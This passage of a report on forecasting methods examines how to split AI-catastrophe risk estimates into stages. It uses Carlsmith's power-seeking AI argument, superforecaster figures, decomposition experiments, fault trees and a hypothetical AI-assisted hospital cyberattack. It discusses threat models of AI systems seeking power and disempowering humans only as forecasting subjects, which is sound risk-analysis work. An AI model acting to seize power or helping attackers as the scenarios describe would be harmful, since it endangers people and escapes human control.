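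| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 30% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
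| Total reported | 5% | 30% | 0.3% | 1% |

These forecasts are all more than three years old, and AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so they are now more useful as a test of the method than as estimates of the risk. Carlsmith has since raised his estimate above 10 per cent, which EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* attributes to unexpectedly fast progress in AI capabilities. Earlier arrival can't explain the whole change, because his other five figures give only 8 per cent even if the timelines premise is set to 100 per cent. He must have raised the probability of another premise too, or revised the total directly.

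Splitting the forecast helped show where the superforecasters of May 2023 disagreed with Carlsmith. Their estimate for the first three premises together was 42 per cent, twice his 21 per cent, but their estimate for the last three was 0.5 per cent, a fiftieth of his 25 per cent. They thought dangerous systems more likely than he did, but thought such systems much less likely to take over. The overall estimates alone (1 against 5 per cent) would have hidden this. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) also notes that the final premise is largely a question of ethics, since it concerns how bad the loss of human control would be. Carlsmith was therefore less inclined to defer to the forecasters' 40 per cent on that premise.

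### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, merged the report's six premises into three in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He put them at 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He thought even this was a little low, partly because he had made the estimates quickly without properly allowing for the multi-stage fallacy. His third premise, at 95 per cent, covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures for the same stretch multiply to 25 per cent, so the two disagree far more about how likely it is than about how many stages to split it into.

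Soares and Lifland also object to the direction of the split. Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe, so each added premise makes catastrophe look less likely. Soares and Lifland think safety is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In one version of the argument, a leading developer must have enough time to understand how to build a controllable system, then build it, deploy it and use it to protect everyone else. Meanwhile, governments must not interfere disastrously and competitors must not force the developer to move faster.

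For someone who gives middling answers, the estimated risk depends heavily on whether the stages lead to catastrophe or to safety. Answering 0.7 to each of six questions gives a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. In principle both framings should give the same risk, because the probability of catastrophe is 1 minus the probability of safety.

Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, where good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they will probably win. He wanted estimators to ask how humanity might reach a state in which nobody deploys an AI system that would take power. He thought Carlsmith's wording leads people to picture one AI system or one group of systems. If many companies and governments can each build a dangerous system, the right probabilities for some stages may be close to 1, but people avoid such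 answers because the numbers seem overconfident.

Carlsmith replied that a full "win state" was too broad a target because it would bring in human misuse of obedient AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. But he accepted that a state in which no actor deploys such systems is important and that his report could have stressed it more. Lifland answered that one can leave out the mediocre futures and still ask which states are stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

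A list of requirements for safety needs the same scrutiny as a list of steps to disaster, because some items may not be necessary. For example, there could be enough time if a single developer were years ahead or if all the leading developers were cautious. Some accident models have the opposite structure, in which several layers of protection must all fail before anyone is harmed. Which structure fits AI depends on facts about developers and defences, and an organiser who is unsure should have estimators work both from the steps to disaster and from the requirements for safety.

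### What the superforecasters' totals can be compared with

The superforecasters gave figures in May 2023 that multiply to 0.2 per cent, but they reported a total of 1 per cent, five times as much. This difference may not be a valid test of the fallacy, so it does not establish that splitting made the risk look too small.

The way Good Judgment computed the figures does not support this. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters worked alone. The organisers then moved the questions to a platform where other superforecasters joined and forecasters could challenge each other, and the forecasters made their final updates in May 2023. According to Carlsmith, each published figure is the median of everyone's latest answer to one question. The median for disempowerment and the median for the total can come from different people, so multiplying the medians need not reproduce the median total, even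 if every person multiplied correctly. In the September round, the difference was in the opposite direction, with the product of the medians at 0.9 per cent and the median total at 0.3 per cent.

The individual answers from September 2022 are a better test. Eighteen of the forecasters gave a single number for the total, and for 12 of them it was about the product of their own six answers. Those 12 may well have calculated their totals, in which case the totals aren't an independent check on the stages. Two others gave totals far above the product, one 15 per cent against 0.4 per cent and the other 5 per cent against 0.007 per cent. A third gave a total below the product, at 12 per cent against 16 per cent. Among the earlier reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a total of 65 per cent against a product of 44 per cent, although his total may include other routes to catastrophe. He too raised the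 multi-stage fallacy.

Good Judgment warned the superforecasters in its survey that the structure might bias them towards low numbers, and asked whether the product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly for catastrophe "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true". The restriction to those worlds matters because a direct estimate for catastrophe by any route should be higher than the product anyway. Lifland, for example, gave 30 per cent for the six premises together, but expected to give 35 to 40 per cent for any existential catastrophe that involved AI.

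The panel also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its median forecast was a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Comparing this with the 1 per cent is misleading, partly because the 6 per cent is conditional on AGI, to which the panel gave a 40 per cent chance by 2070. Multiplying 6 per cent by 40 per cent gives 2.4 per cent, though this is again a product of medians. The AGI question also allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and counts every kind of loss of control, including kinds that skip one of the six premises.

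Even the 40 per cent for AGI and the 80 per cent for Carlsmith's systems are hard to compare. The first is the probability that AGI will exist, and the second is the probability that it will be possible and affordable to build systems that meet a different definition. Carlsmith calls the two answers technically compatible but leaves open whether the definitions justify so large a gap. The superforecasters' figures therefore neither confirm nor refute the multiple-stage fallacy. To test it, an organiser would need the same people to judge the same event by both methods, giving their direct answer first.

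### Experiments on splitting

Most experiments on splitting concern quantities that the researchers could look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave 151 people either a direct question or the same question in parts. Those given the parts did better, especially on problems they knew little about.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found limits to this result. They gave ten problems to 280 people. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated components that the researchers then combined. The table shows the factor by which the typical answer was too high or too low, so a perfect answer would score 1.

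| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year, in pairs | 20 | 16 |
| Men's trousers made per year, in pairs | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
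| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six quantities run into the millions or billions, and splitting improved the estimates for five of them. The other four are in the thousands or below, and splitting made the estimates worse for three of them. The Argentine question went badly because its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. One part was the population of the United States, which the typical person got wrong by a factor of two. People were also overconfident with both methods. Those who answered directly expected 39 per cent of their estimates to fall within a tenth of the true value, but 11 per cent did. With split questions, they expected 33 per cent to fall within that range, but 9 per cent did.

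MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that small probabilities, such as a one in 100 million chance of dying from botulism next year, may be hard to grasp in the same way as very large quantities, but they didn't test any such problem. Their finding fits the table of middling answers above, where splitting helped with the rare outcome and hurt with the one with even odds. This indirectly supports splitting when the total probability is tiny.

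Henrion, Fischer and Mullin got a less encouraging result in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). People gave ranges for unknown quantities, either directly or by first estimating each quantity's components. Some chose their own components, and others used ones the researchers supplied. Splitting improved neither the accuracy of the central estimates nor the calibration of the ranges, whoever chose the components. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and split estimates too high.

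The most favourable evidence for splitting probability estimates comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. But these splits took a weighted average of the cases in which the related event happens and those in which it does not. The marginal probability of a break-in at the hospital is such an average. Averaging lets random errors cancel and makes extreme answers milder. A chained estimate multiplies its errors, so this result does not carry over to it directly.

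Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula for the random error of a split estimate from the properties of its components, and compared it with the error of a direct estimate. For a chain of six stages with independent errors, each typically about 20 per cent, the error in the product is typically about 50 per cent (roughly 20 per cent times the square root of six). Splitting then reduces random error only if a direct estimate of the total would be off by more than that. Errors that all run in the same direction compound instead of partly cancelling out. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review by MacGregor, warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to such correlated errors. These are a risk in AI forecasts because a forecaster's general optimism or pessimism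 about AI can easily affect every stage.

Splitting a forecast more finely helps only in some cases. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) drops the assumption, made in older analyses, that people judge each part equally precisely however many parts there are. It finds that splitting always helps in some cases, never helps in others, and sometimes helps only near a best number of parts. *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (Andradòttir and Bier, 1998) adds that the usual advice in favour of informative splits holds when people can estimate the probabilities of the conditioning events fairly precisely. Both papers analyse weighted averages rather than chains of stages, but a 20-stage chain also needs 20 good judgements.

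### Choosing a method

Splitting makes most sense when the total probability is probably very small and the estimators know something about the separate stages. A hospital's security staff may have no idea how likely an AI-assisted outage is, but they know how often phishing emails get through and how quickly they can restore their systems. Different experts can also judge different stages. If the aim is to find a bottleneck or see where two people disagree, the stages are worth having even when the product of their probabilities is unreliable, as they were for Carlsmith and the superforecasters. *When does algorithmic decomposition help?* (Baron, 1991) suggests that splitting may help decisions more than it helps numerical estimates.

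The list of stages should be short. An estimator who pulls answers a fifth of the way towards 50 per cent will put even a certain stage at 0.9, so including a nearly certain stage lowers the total estimate by up to a tenth without adding information. After the argument about cryonics, Kaufman made a new model that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed. Merging such steps into a neighbouring stage has the same effect, and the estimator still considers them.

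Asking directly for the total probability is better than splitting the forecast when the outcome is neither very likely nor very unlikely, or when forecasters know as little about the stages as about the whole. It also suits an outcome with so many routes that any list would miss most of them. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a small trial with about 20 people before deciding. If the participants disagree less about the direct estimate than about the parts and the combined result, the direct estimate is the better choice. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, but wide disagreement about a stage suggests that splitting the problem has not made it easier.

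For a pathway with serious consequences, asking for both a direct estimate of the total probability and estimates for each stage adds little more than a question or two. Estimators should give the direct estimate before they see the stages, because afterwards many will multiply the stage probabilities, as the superforecasters seem to have done. The direct question should name the same pathway and deadline as the stages, and a separate question should cover the outcome by any route. A second chain of stages, leading to safety, can then show whether the answers depend on which outcome the stages lead to.

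When the two results differ, people tend to settle on something in between, as MacGregor and Armstrong report from an earlier study in which people had to reconcile two estimates of the same quantity. A compromise makes sense only if both figures contain some independent information. The superforecaster with a product of 0.4 per cent and a total of 15 per cent would have done better to review the six premises and find which answer they did not believe, or which route to catastrophe the premises had left out.

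## Drawing the pathway: stages, alternatives and omissions

Estimators judge only the stages an organiser gives them, so a mistake in the list affects the overall probability, however good their answers are. The organiser draws up the list by working backward from the harm, checking that each stage is necessary for it, and looking for other ways the harm could happen.

### Working back from the harm

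The organiser starts by defining the harm and the dates, for example, "Between 1 January and 31 December, staff at the hospital cannot use its clinical systems for more than 24 hours in a row, because of an attack in which the group used help from a commercial AI model." The dates apply to the outage, so a break-in on 30 December that stops the systems in January doesn't count. "A cyberattack on a hospital" is too loose, because it covers anything from a stolen mailing list to deaths in intensive care.

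The next step is to work backward from the harm, asking what must have been true just before it and then what must have been true before that. For the systems to stay down for more than a day, the attackers must have disabled them and the hospital must have failed to restore them in time. To disable them, the attackers needed access to the network. Murray and colleagues build their cyberattack models in much the same way, starting from the damaging event and breaking it down into its necessary or sufficient components.

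A stage belongs in the chain if the harm, as defined, could not happen without it. Otherwise there is another route to the harm, and the organiser can drop the stage, reword it to cover both routes, or draw the second route as a separate branch. AI help belongs in the chain here only because the definition of the harm mentions it. If the harm were defined as a long outage by any means, AI help would be optional, and the total would have to include attacks without it.

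A systematic way to look for alternative routes is to list possible attackers, targets and methods and combine them. Murray and colleagues got 560 combinations from their lists, then used historical data, plausibility and the likely effect of AI to choose among them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ended up with nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The selection favours attacks that have happened before. Experts suggested that AI might also make entirely new combinations possible, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. The methodology paper defends the bias because novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That defence is weaker for a forecast that runs to 2030 or 2070.

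Finally, the organiser words each stage so that a later observer could say whether it happened. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute did this for 75 questions about AI risk. They give "major progress in interpretability by 2030" as an example of a topic that is not yet a question, because people could dispute what counts as major. One finished question, on AI systems taking over administrative power, resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or if any of four similar conditions is met. The question writers checked each draft for cases where it would resolve as "yes" although the intended event had not happened, or as "no" although it had.

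Precise wording can also make a required stage optional. "The group obtains useful help from an AI model" is hard to check. "The model writes malicious software that the group uses" is easier to check, but a group that used the model only to write convincing phishing emails would skip this stage and could still cause the outage. The organiser should therefore repeat the test after every change of wording. Some facts may also never come to light, such as whether the attackers used AI at all. Requiring a police report as proof would settle the question, but the estimators would then be judging the probability of documented AI help, which is lower than the probability of AI help.

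### A "required" stage that attackers can bypass

Suppose the organiser adds a stage between the break-in and the outage, in which the group gets malicious software past the hospital's antivirus protection. Suppose also that the software gets past in half of the AI-assisted break-ins. The outage doesn't require this stage, because a group that has stolen an administrator's password could shut down the clinical systems with the hospital's own management tools.

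| After an AI-assisted break-in | Probability | Long outage follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gets past the protection | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Protection blocks the software | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Either | 1.0 | | 0.40 |

The two rows add up to 0.4, the original probability of a long outage after a break-in with AI help, so the correct total is still 4 per cent. The chain with the extra stage gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3 per cent. The figures and the multiplication are correct, but the organiser is presenting the probability of one route as the probability of the harm. An estimator who leaves the last stage at its original 0.4 will get 2 per cent.

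Suppose a stage has probability q, and the harm follows with probability h₁ if the stage happens and h₀ if it doesn't. A chain that includes the stage counts q × h₁ and leaves out (1 − q) × h₀. The stage passes the test when h₀ is zero.

Some optional stages have no effect on the harm. If the group steals patient records in 70 per cent of break-ins, and the theft doesn't change the chance of an outage, listing it as a stage lowers the final estimate by 30 per cent for no reason. Five such stages would lower it by 83 per cent, so someone could make a risk look small by padding the list. The organiser should remove the theft from the list. For the antivirus stage, the organiser can either go back to asking about the outage in one question or keep both rows of the table and add them.

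### How people react to missing branches

The test can identify stages that don't belong, but not routes that nobody has thought of. Estimators are also unlikely to notice that a route is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in experiments reported in *Fault Trees* (1978) and again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

In one study, college students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw the full version, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw versions with three of the named branches removed. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch, and were warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

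| Starting failures out of 100 | Full tree (93 students) | First cut tree (29) | Second cut tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | removed |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | removed |
| Mischief | 5 | removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| "All other" needed to match the full tree | | 47 | 61 |

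Students who saw a cut tree assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see, when they should have assigned them to "all other problems". The study compared groups of students with each other and not with repair records, so it shows that the diagram affected their answers but not which answers were most accurate. A second study found the same result, and people who saw a cut tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. An incomplete diagram may therefore lower a direct estimate of the total probability as well as the product of the stage probabilities.

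Experience helped only partly. In another round, 13 professional mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the first cut tree. Those who saw the cut tree put 22 failures in 100 under "all other problems", but the answers of those who saw the full tree implied that 44 belonged there. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing failures to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved about a sixth. But the mechanics had about 15 years of experience and were judging a familiar machine, and AI experts have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

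Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where is the fault in fault trees*, replicated the finding and tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results mainly supported the first, with uncertainty about the branches adding to the problem. The habit of starting from equal shares could also contribute, since an equal share is 14 per cent with seven branches and 25 per cent with four.

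If the main problem is that causes don't come to mind, the organiser can prompt for them. Slovic and colleagues list things that experts have overlooked in other technologies, and several also apply to AI pathways. Operators make mistakes, as when those at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's condition. A safety measure can change people's behaviour, as when dams and levees encourage building on flood plains. One event can also disable several safeguards at once. A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, for example, damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

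### How naming routes raises their probability

Prompting has its own side effect. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), propose that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true and not B is

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

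Splitting an event into named parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support because each part brings its own evidence to mind. Suppose the listed ways into the hospital together have a support of 9 and "some other way" has a support of 1, which gives the other ways a probability of 10 per cent. If the organiser replaces "some other way" with a dishonest employee, a supplier's software and a stolen laptop, each with a support of 1, their combined probability is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent.

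The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) report in *The Unlikelihood Effect* that later studies found similar effects for patients' chances of survival, financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts. *Fault Trees* had already reported a version of the effect, in which people judged a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. Adding detail to a branch without dividing it had little effect.

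Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Karmarkar and Kupor told 390 online participants that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also saw a list of the seven kinds of flea that carried it, and others saw the same list with a probability for each kind, adding up to 58 per cent. Participants who saw the separate probabilities rated the infection as less likely, although they knew the total. The list alone did not have this effect. Participants answered on a scale from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", so the experiment measured how likely the infection felt rather than a numerical forecast. Still, the result is another reason to ask for the direct total first.

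Estimators therefore overlook routes when the list is short, and a long list can make unlikely routes seem important. An organiser with enough estimators can give half of them a short list and half a long one, and report how the two groups' estimates differ. Asking for numbers of cases instead of probabilities also helps, since Tversky and Koehler found a smaller unpacking effect for frequencies.

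### How finely to divide the pathway

The organiser also has to decide how much each stage should cover. Murray and colleagues favour fairly narrow stages for the success of an attack. An expert can judge a narrow stage without weighing many factors at once, and most AI capability tests measure narrow skills, so one test can inform one stage. Narrow stages also show where AI matters most. The stages in the nine cyber models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Estimated uplift is higher for three of these tactics (getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage) than for the other 11.

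But a narrow stage covers fewer ways of succeeding. Someone who judges whether a group will get into the network can draw on a general sense of how often such groups succeed, by whatever means. If the organiser instead splits the break-in into "the group steals a staff password" and "the password gives it access to the clinical systems", the estimate no longer covers other ways of getting in. Murray and colleagues also warn that estimators may imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow stages.

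| | Steals a password | Password is enough | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimator, thinking of any nurse | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Second estimator, thinking of an administrator | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Average of each column | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The two nearly agree about the break-in, at 6 and 8 per cent. But multiplying their average answers for the two steps gives 16 per cent, at least twice what either of them believes, because the averages mix a password that is easy to steal with one that opens everything. The organiser can prevent this by specifying whose password is stolen and adding a branch for the other kind, or by keeping the break-in as one stage.

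Murray and colleagues use five rules to decide whether to split a stage or keep it whole:

- Keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the steps capture all the ways in which AI could make a difference.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.
- Leave out "nice to haves", which help the attackers but which they can do without.
- Leave out a step if it would fail for the same reasons as an earlier one, because the chain would count those failures twice.
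- Don't split a stage if choosing the parts would introduce more error than an overall judgement. This is usually the case when there are data on how often the stage succeeds but not on how.

The first and last rules conflict, so the choice between them should depend on the available evidence. If hospitals record how many attempted break-ins succeed but not how the attackers got in, the break-in should stay a single stage. If the organiser wants to know whether AI makes phishing more effective, and has trial results on AI-written emails, phishing should be a separate stage.

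At the workshop Jackson and colleagues report on, participants doubted that current data justify very detailed models. Detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make the result highly sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. It also multiplies the relationships to consider, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Fine stages are easiest to justify in cybersecurity, which has incident records and a shared catalogue of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so coarser stages are safer there.

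### A probability for unlisted routes

However careful the search, some routes will be missing. Modellers can allow for them with a leak term, a probability that the harm comes about in a way the model doesn't include. For independent routes, the "or" formula gains one more factor:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − P1) × (1 − P2) × … × (1 − Pn)

A model can also include a leak, the probability that the harm happens without a stage that is supposed to be required. In the antivirus example, the leak was the 0.2 chance of a long outage when the protection worked.

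Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero in both kinds of gate to keep their first models simple, though they acknowledge that the term is important and don't claim to have included every path. Their totals are therefore probabilities of harm by the listed routes only. A leak can change a small total more than a large one.

| Total from listed routes | With a leak of 0.1% | With a leak of 1% |
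|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.04% | 0.14% | 1.04% |

In the bottom row, a leak of 1 per cent makes the total 26 times as large, and almost all of it comes from routes that nobody has described. Further work on the listed stages would hardly improve such an estimate. Omitted routes matter most when someone compares the total with a limit. If the limit is 1 per cent, a listed total of 0.4 per cent is below it, but a leak of 1 per cent would put the true figure above the limit. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider lower-bound estimates useful for finding the main pathways or comparing safety measures, but less suitable for setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe. They add that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

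The size of the leak is hard to choose because it covers routes nobody has thought of. One way to estimate it is to ask how many of 100 long outages with AI help would come about in a way that is not on the list. If the answer is 20, the listed routes account for 80 per cent of the risk, so their total of 4 per cent is divided by 0.8 to give an overall risk of 5 per cent. The car experiment suggests that people's answers will be too low. Students who saw the first cut tree put 14 failures in 100 under "all other problems", when the full tree implied 47. If the listed routes total 4 per cent, an answer of 14 gives an overall risk of 4.7 per cent, and an answer of 47 gives 7.5 per cent.

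Historical rates are a better guide where they exist, because they include every cause, including those nobody foresaw. Slovic and colleagues point out that about one in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, although engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams. If a model of a dam's known weaknesses gave one in 3,000, the difference would suggest a leak of about 0.3 per cent. A similar comparison is possible for hospital outages but not for AI catastrophes. For the latter, an organiser can show the total for several leak values, as in the table, so that readers can see how much it depends on the value chosen.

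### Finding informative events with conditional trees

When the harm is as remote as human extinction, it may not be obvious which earlier events are worth asking about. McCaslin and colleagues developed conditional trees to find these events. A conditional tree is a simple diagram of events that would make a final outcome more or less likely, with an estimate of how much each event would change the outcome's probability.

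The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then suggested events that would substantially change this figure, usually at three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10 per cent likely, in some cases given that an earlier event in the tree had happened. For each event, the interviewees gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had occurred. The researchers later turned the suggestions into precise questions.

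McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view of the final outcome. In its simplest form, it is the average size of the change, weighted by the probability of each answer. Suppose a forecaster puts a catastrophe at 4 per cent. One event has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would move the forecast to 6 per cent if it happened and 2 per cent if it did not, so the expected change is 2 percentage points. Another event would move the forecast to 50 per cent but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening. Its expected change is about 0.9 points, because the answer will almost certainly be "no", which would barely change the forecast.

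Eight superforecasters then judged 13 of the new questions and 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular questions. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The difference was similar for questions with later dates but not statistically significant. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would reduce the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction by only about 6 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the best popular question.

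The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because people don't choose popular questions for what they reveal about extinction. The scores also measure how much eight people, all relatively sceptical of AI risk, expected to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will. In August 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a series that pairs the extinction question with each of the four most informative indicators.

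The events in a conditional tree are not necessarily stages of a pathway. AI systems could cause extinction without first blocking people from voting, so multiplying by the probability of that event would make the total too low. The tree avoids this problem if forecasters give the probability of extinction both with and without the event, and the organiser weights each answer by the probability of that case and adds the results. An event can be a stage in a chain only if the harm could not happen without it, so the organiser has to check this first. Other events can still serve as warning signs or as starting points for separate branches.

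The full procedure was laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. An organiser who already has a draft pathway could ask a few people who disagree about the total probability which events before the deadline would change their minds.

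## Asking for a probability given that earlier stages happened

Once the pathway is settled, the organiser asks for a probability at each stage. The first is an ordinary forecast. The later ones are harder because the estimator has to judge a world that nobody has observed and that may seem unlikely. For the break-in, they have to imagine that the group has AI help, work out what this implies about the group, the AI model and the hospital, and then judge how likely the break-in is. By the fifth stage, they have to imagine that four earlier events have all happened. McCaslin and colleagues list conditional forecasts, along with low probabilities and distant dates, among the things that made their AI questions unusually difficult.

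In theory, supposing that something has happened should lead to the same probability as finding out that it has, provided you learn nothing else. Yudkowsky suspected that people who only suppose that something surprising has happened revise their beliefs too little, and experiments give this some support.

### Supposing compared with learning

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared learning that something is true with supposing it, in three experiments with Princeton students. In the first, 40 students looked through five decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square, and the students saw each card for about half a second, too briefly to count. They then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down. For half of the students, the experimenter uncovered one part of the card, such as the dog, and asked how likely it was that the square was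 green. The other half saw no part of the card and answered the same questions supposing that it showed a dog.

The students who saw part of the card were wrong by 0.09 on average, and those who had to suppose it were wrong by 0.16. In a second experiment, with new students and more lopsided decks, the errors were 0.13 and 0.21. The two groups' average answers hardly differed (0.50 and 0.49 in the first experiment, 0.50 and 0.48 in the second), but these averages could reveal little about bias. The experimenter chose at random whether to ask about green or yellow, so the correct answers averaged about one half. Hedging towards 0.5 does not explain the larger errors, since in the first experiment the students who supposed gave answers further from 0.5 than the others did. The card experiments therefore show that supposing makes answers less accurate, but not that it shifts them in a particular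 direction.

The third experiment is closer to forecasting because it concerned events that happen only once. It used 20 states whose results in the 1992 US presidential election were hard to guess. One group of 20 students watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a state, then estimated the probability of the same result in a second state. Another 20 answered the same questions but only supposed the first result. A control group of 20 estimated the probability for the second state without any condition on the first.

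| Group | Average estimate | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Condition supposed | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Condition learned | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The penalty is the squared distance between the estimate and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, and the supposers did no better. Their average estimate was also statistically indistinguishable from the control group's, as if they had hardly used the condition. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the supposers could not imagine what it would be like to believe the condition. For example, they ask whether you could predict how your other beliefs would change if lions turned up in your neighbourhood.

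With only 20 students in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. The learners also had an advantage unrelated to imagination, which may explain some of the difference between 0.53 and 0.64. By the last of the five questions, they had seen five real results, while the supposers had seen none.

### Evidence that has not arrived yet

A larger experiment avoids this problem. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) tested 450 people online in three groups of 150. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each of two bags contained. A computer picked a bag by a coin flip and drew one ball from it, and the participants estimated the probability that it had picked each bag. The first group saw the ball's colour before answering. The second answered before seeing it, supposing that it was one particular colour. The third also answered in advance, but for both colours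 on the same screen.

People who saw the ball were wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average. Supposing both colours added 2.4 points to the error, an increase of a third, and supposing only one added 4.0 points, an increase of more than half. All three groups tended to move too little from their starting point of 50 per cent. Aina and colleagues measured this with an exponent α:

reported odds = (correct odds)^α

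An α of 1 is correct, and lower values mean that people treat the evidence as weaker than it is. The estimated α was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who supposed both colours and 0.63 for those who supposed one, although the first two did not differ significantly. If the correct probability is 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1), someone with an α of 0.76 would answer about 74 per cent, and someone with an α of 0.63 about 71 per cent.

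With practice over the ten rounds, error grew slightly among people who supposed one colour and shrank among those who supposed both. Before collecting the data, the researchers asked 38 academic economists to compare the accuracy of answering for both colours in advance with that of answering after seeing the ball. Only one expected answering in advance to be less accurate, so an organiser should not rely on intuition about this.

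Comparing the two colours removed the harm in only some cases. If one bag is 70 per cent blue and the other 30 per cent, a blue ball favours the first bag as strongly as an orange ball favours the second. If the bags are 30 and 95 per cent blue, an orange ball favours the first bag by 14 to 1, but a blue ball favours the second by only about 3 to 1.

| Added error compared with seeing the ball | Symmetric evidence | Asymmetric evidence |
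|---|---|---|
| One colour supposed | 4.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Both colours supposed | 1.0 point (not significant) | 3.3 points |

Some participants seem to have treated asymmetric bags as if they were symmetric. About 14 per cent of the paired answers were consistent with this mistake, and these pairs accounted for the increase in error as the bags became more unequal.

The stages of an AI pathway will rarely be symmetric. In the hospital example, AI help multiplies the odds of a break-in by 1.8, while the absence of help divides them by 3.3. An organiser who asks about both cases therefore can't count on the comparison to correct the answers. The problem with balls in bags is also much simpler than an attack on a hospital, because the participants had all the numbers they needed to calculate the answer.

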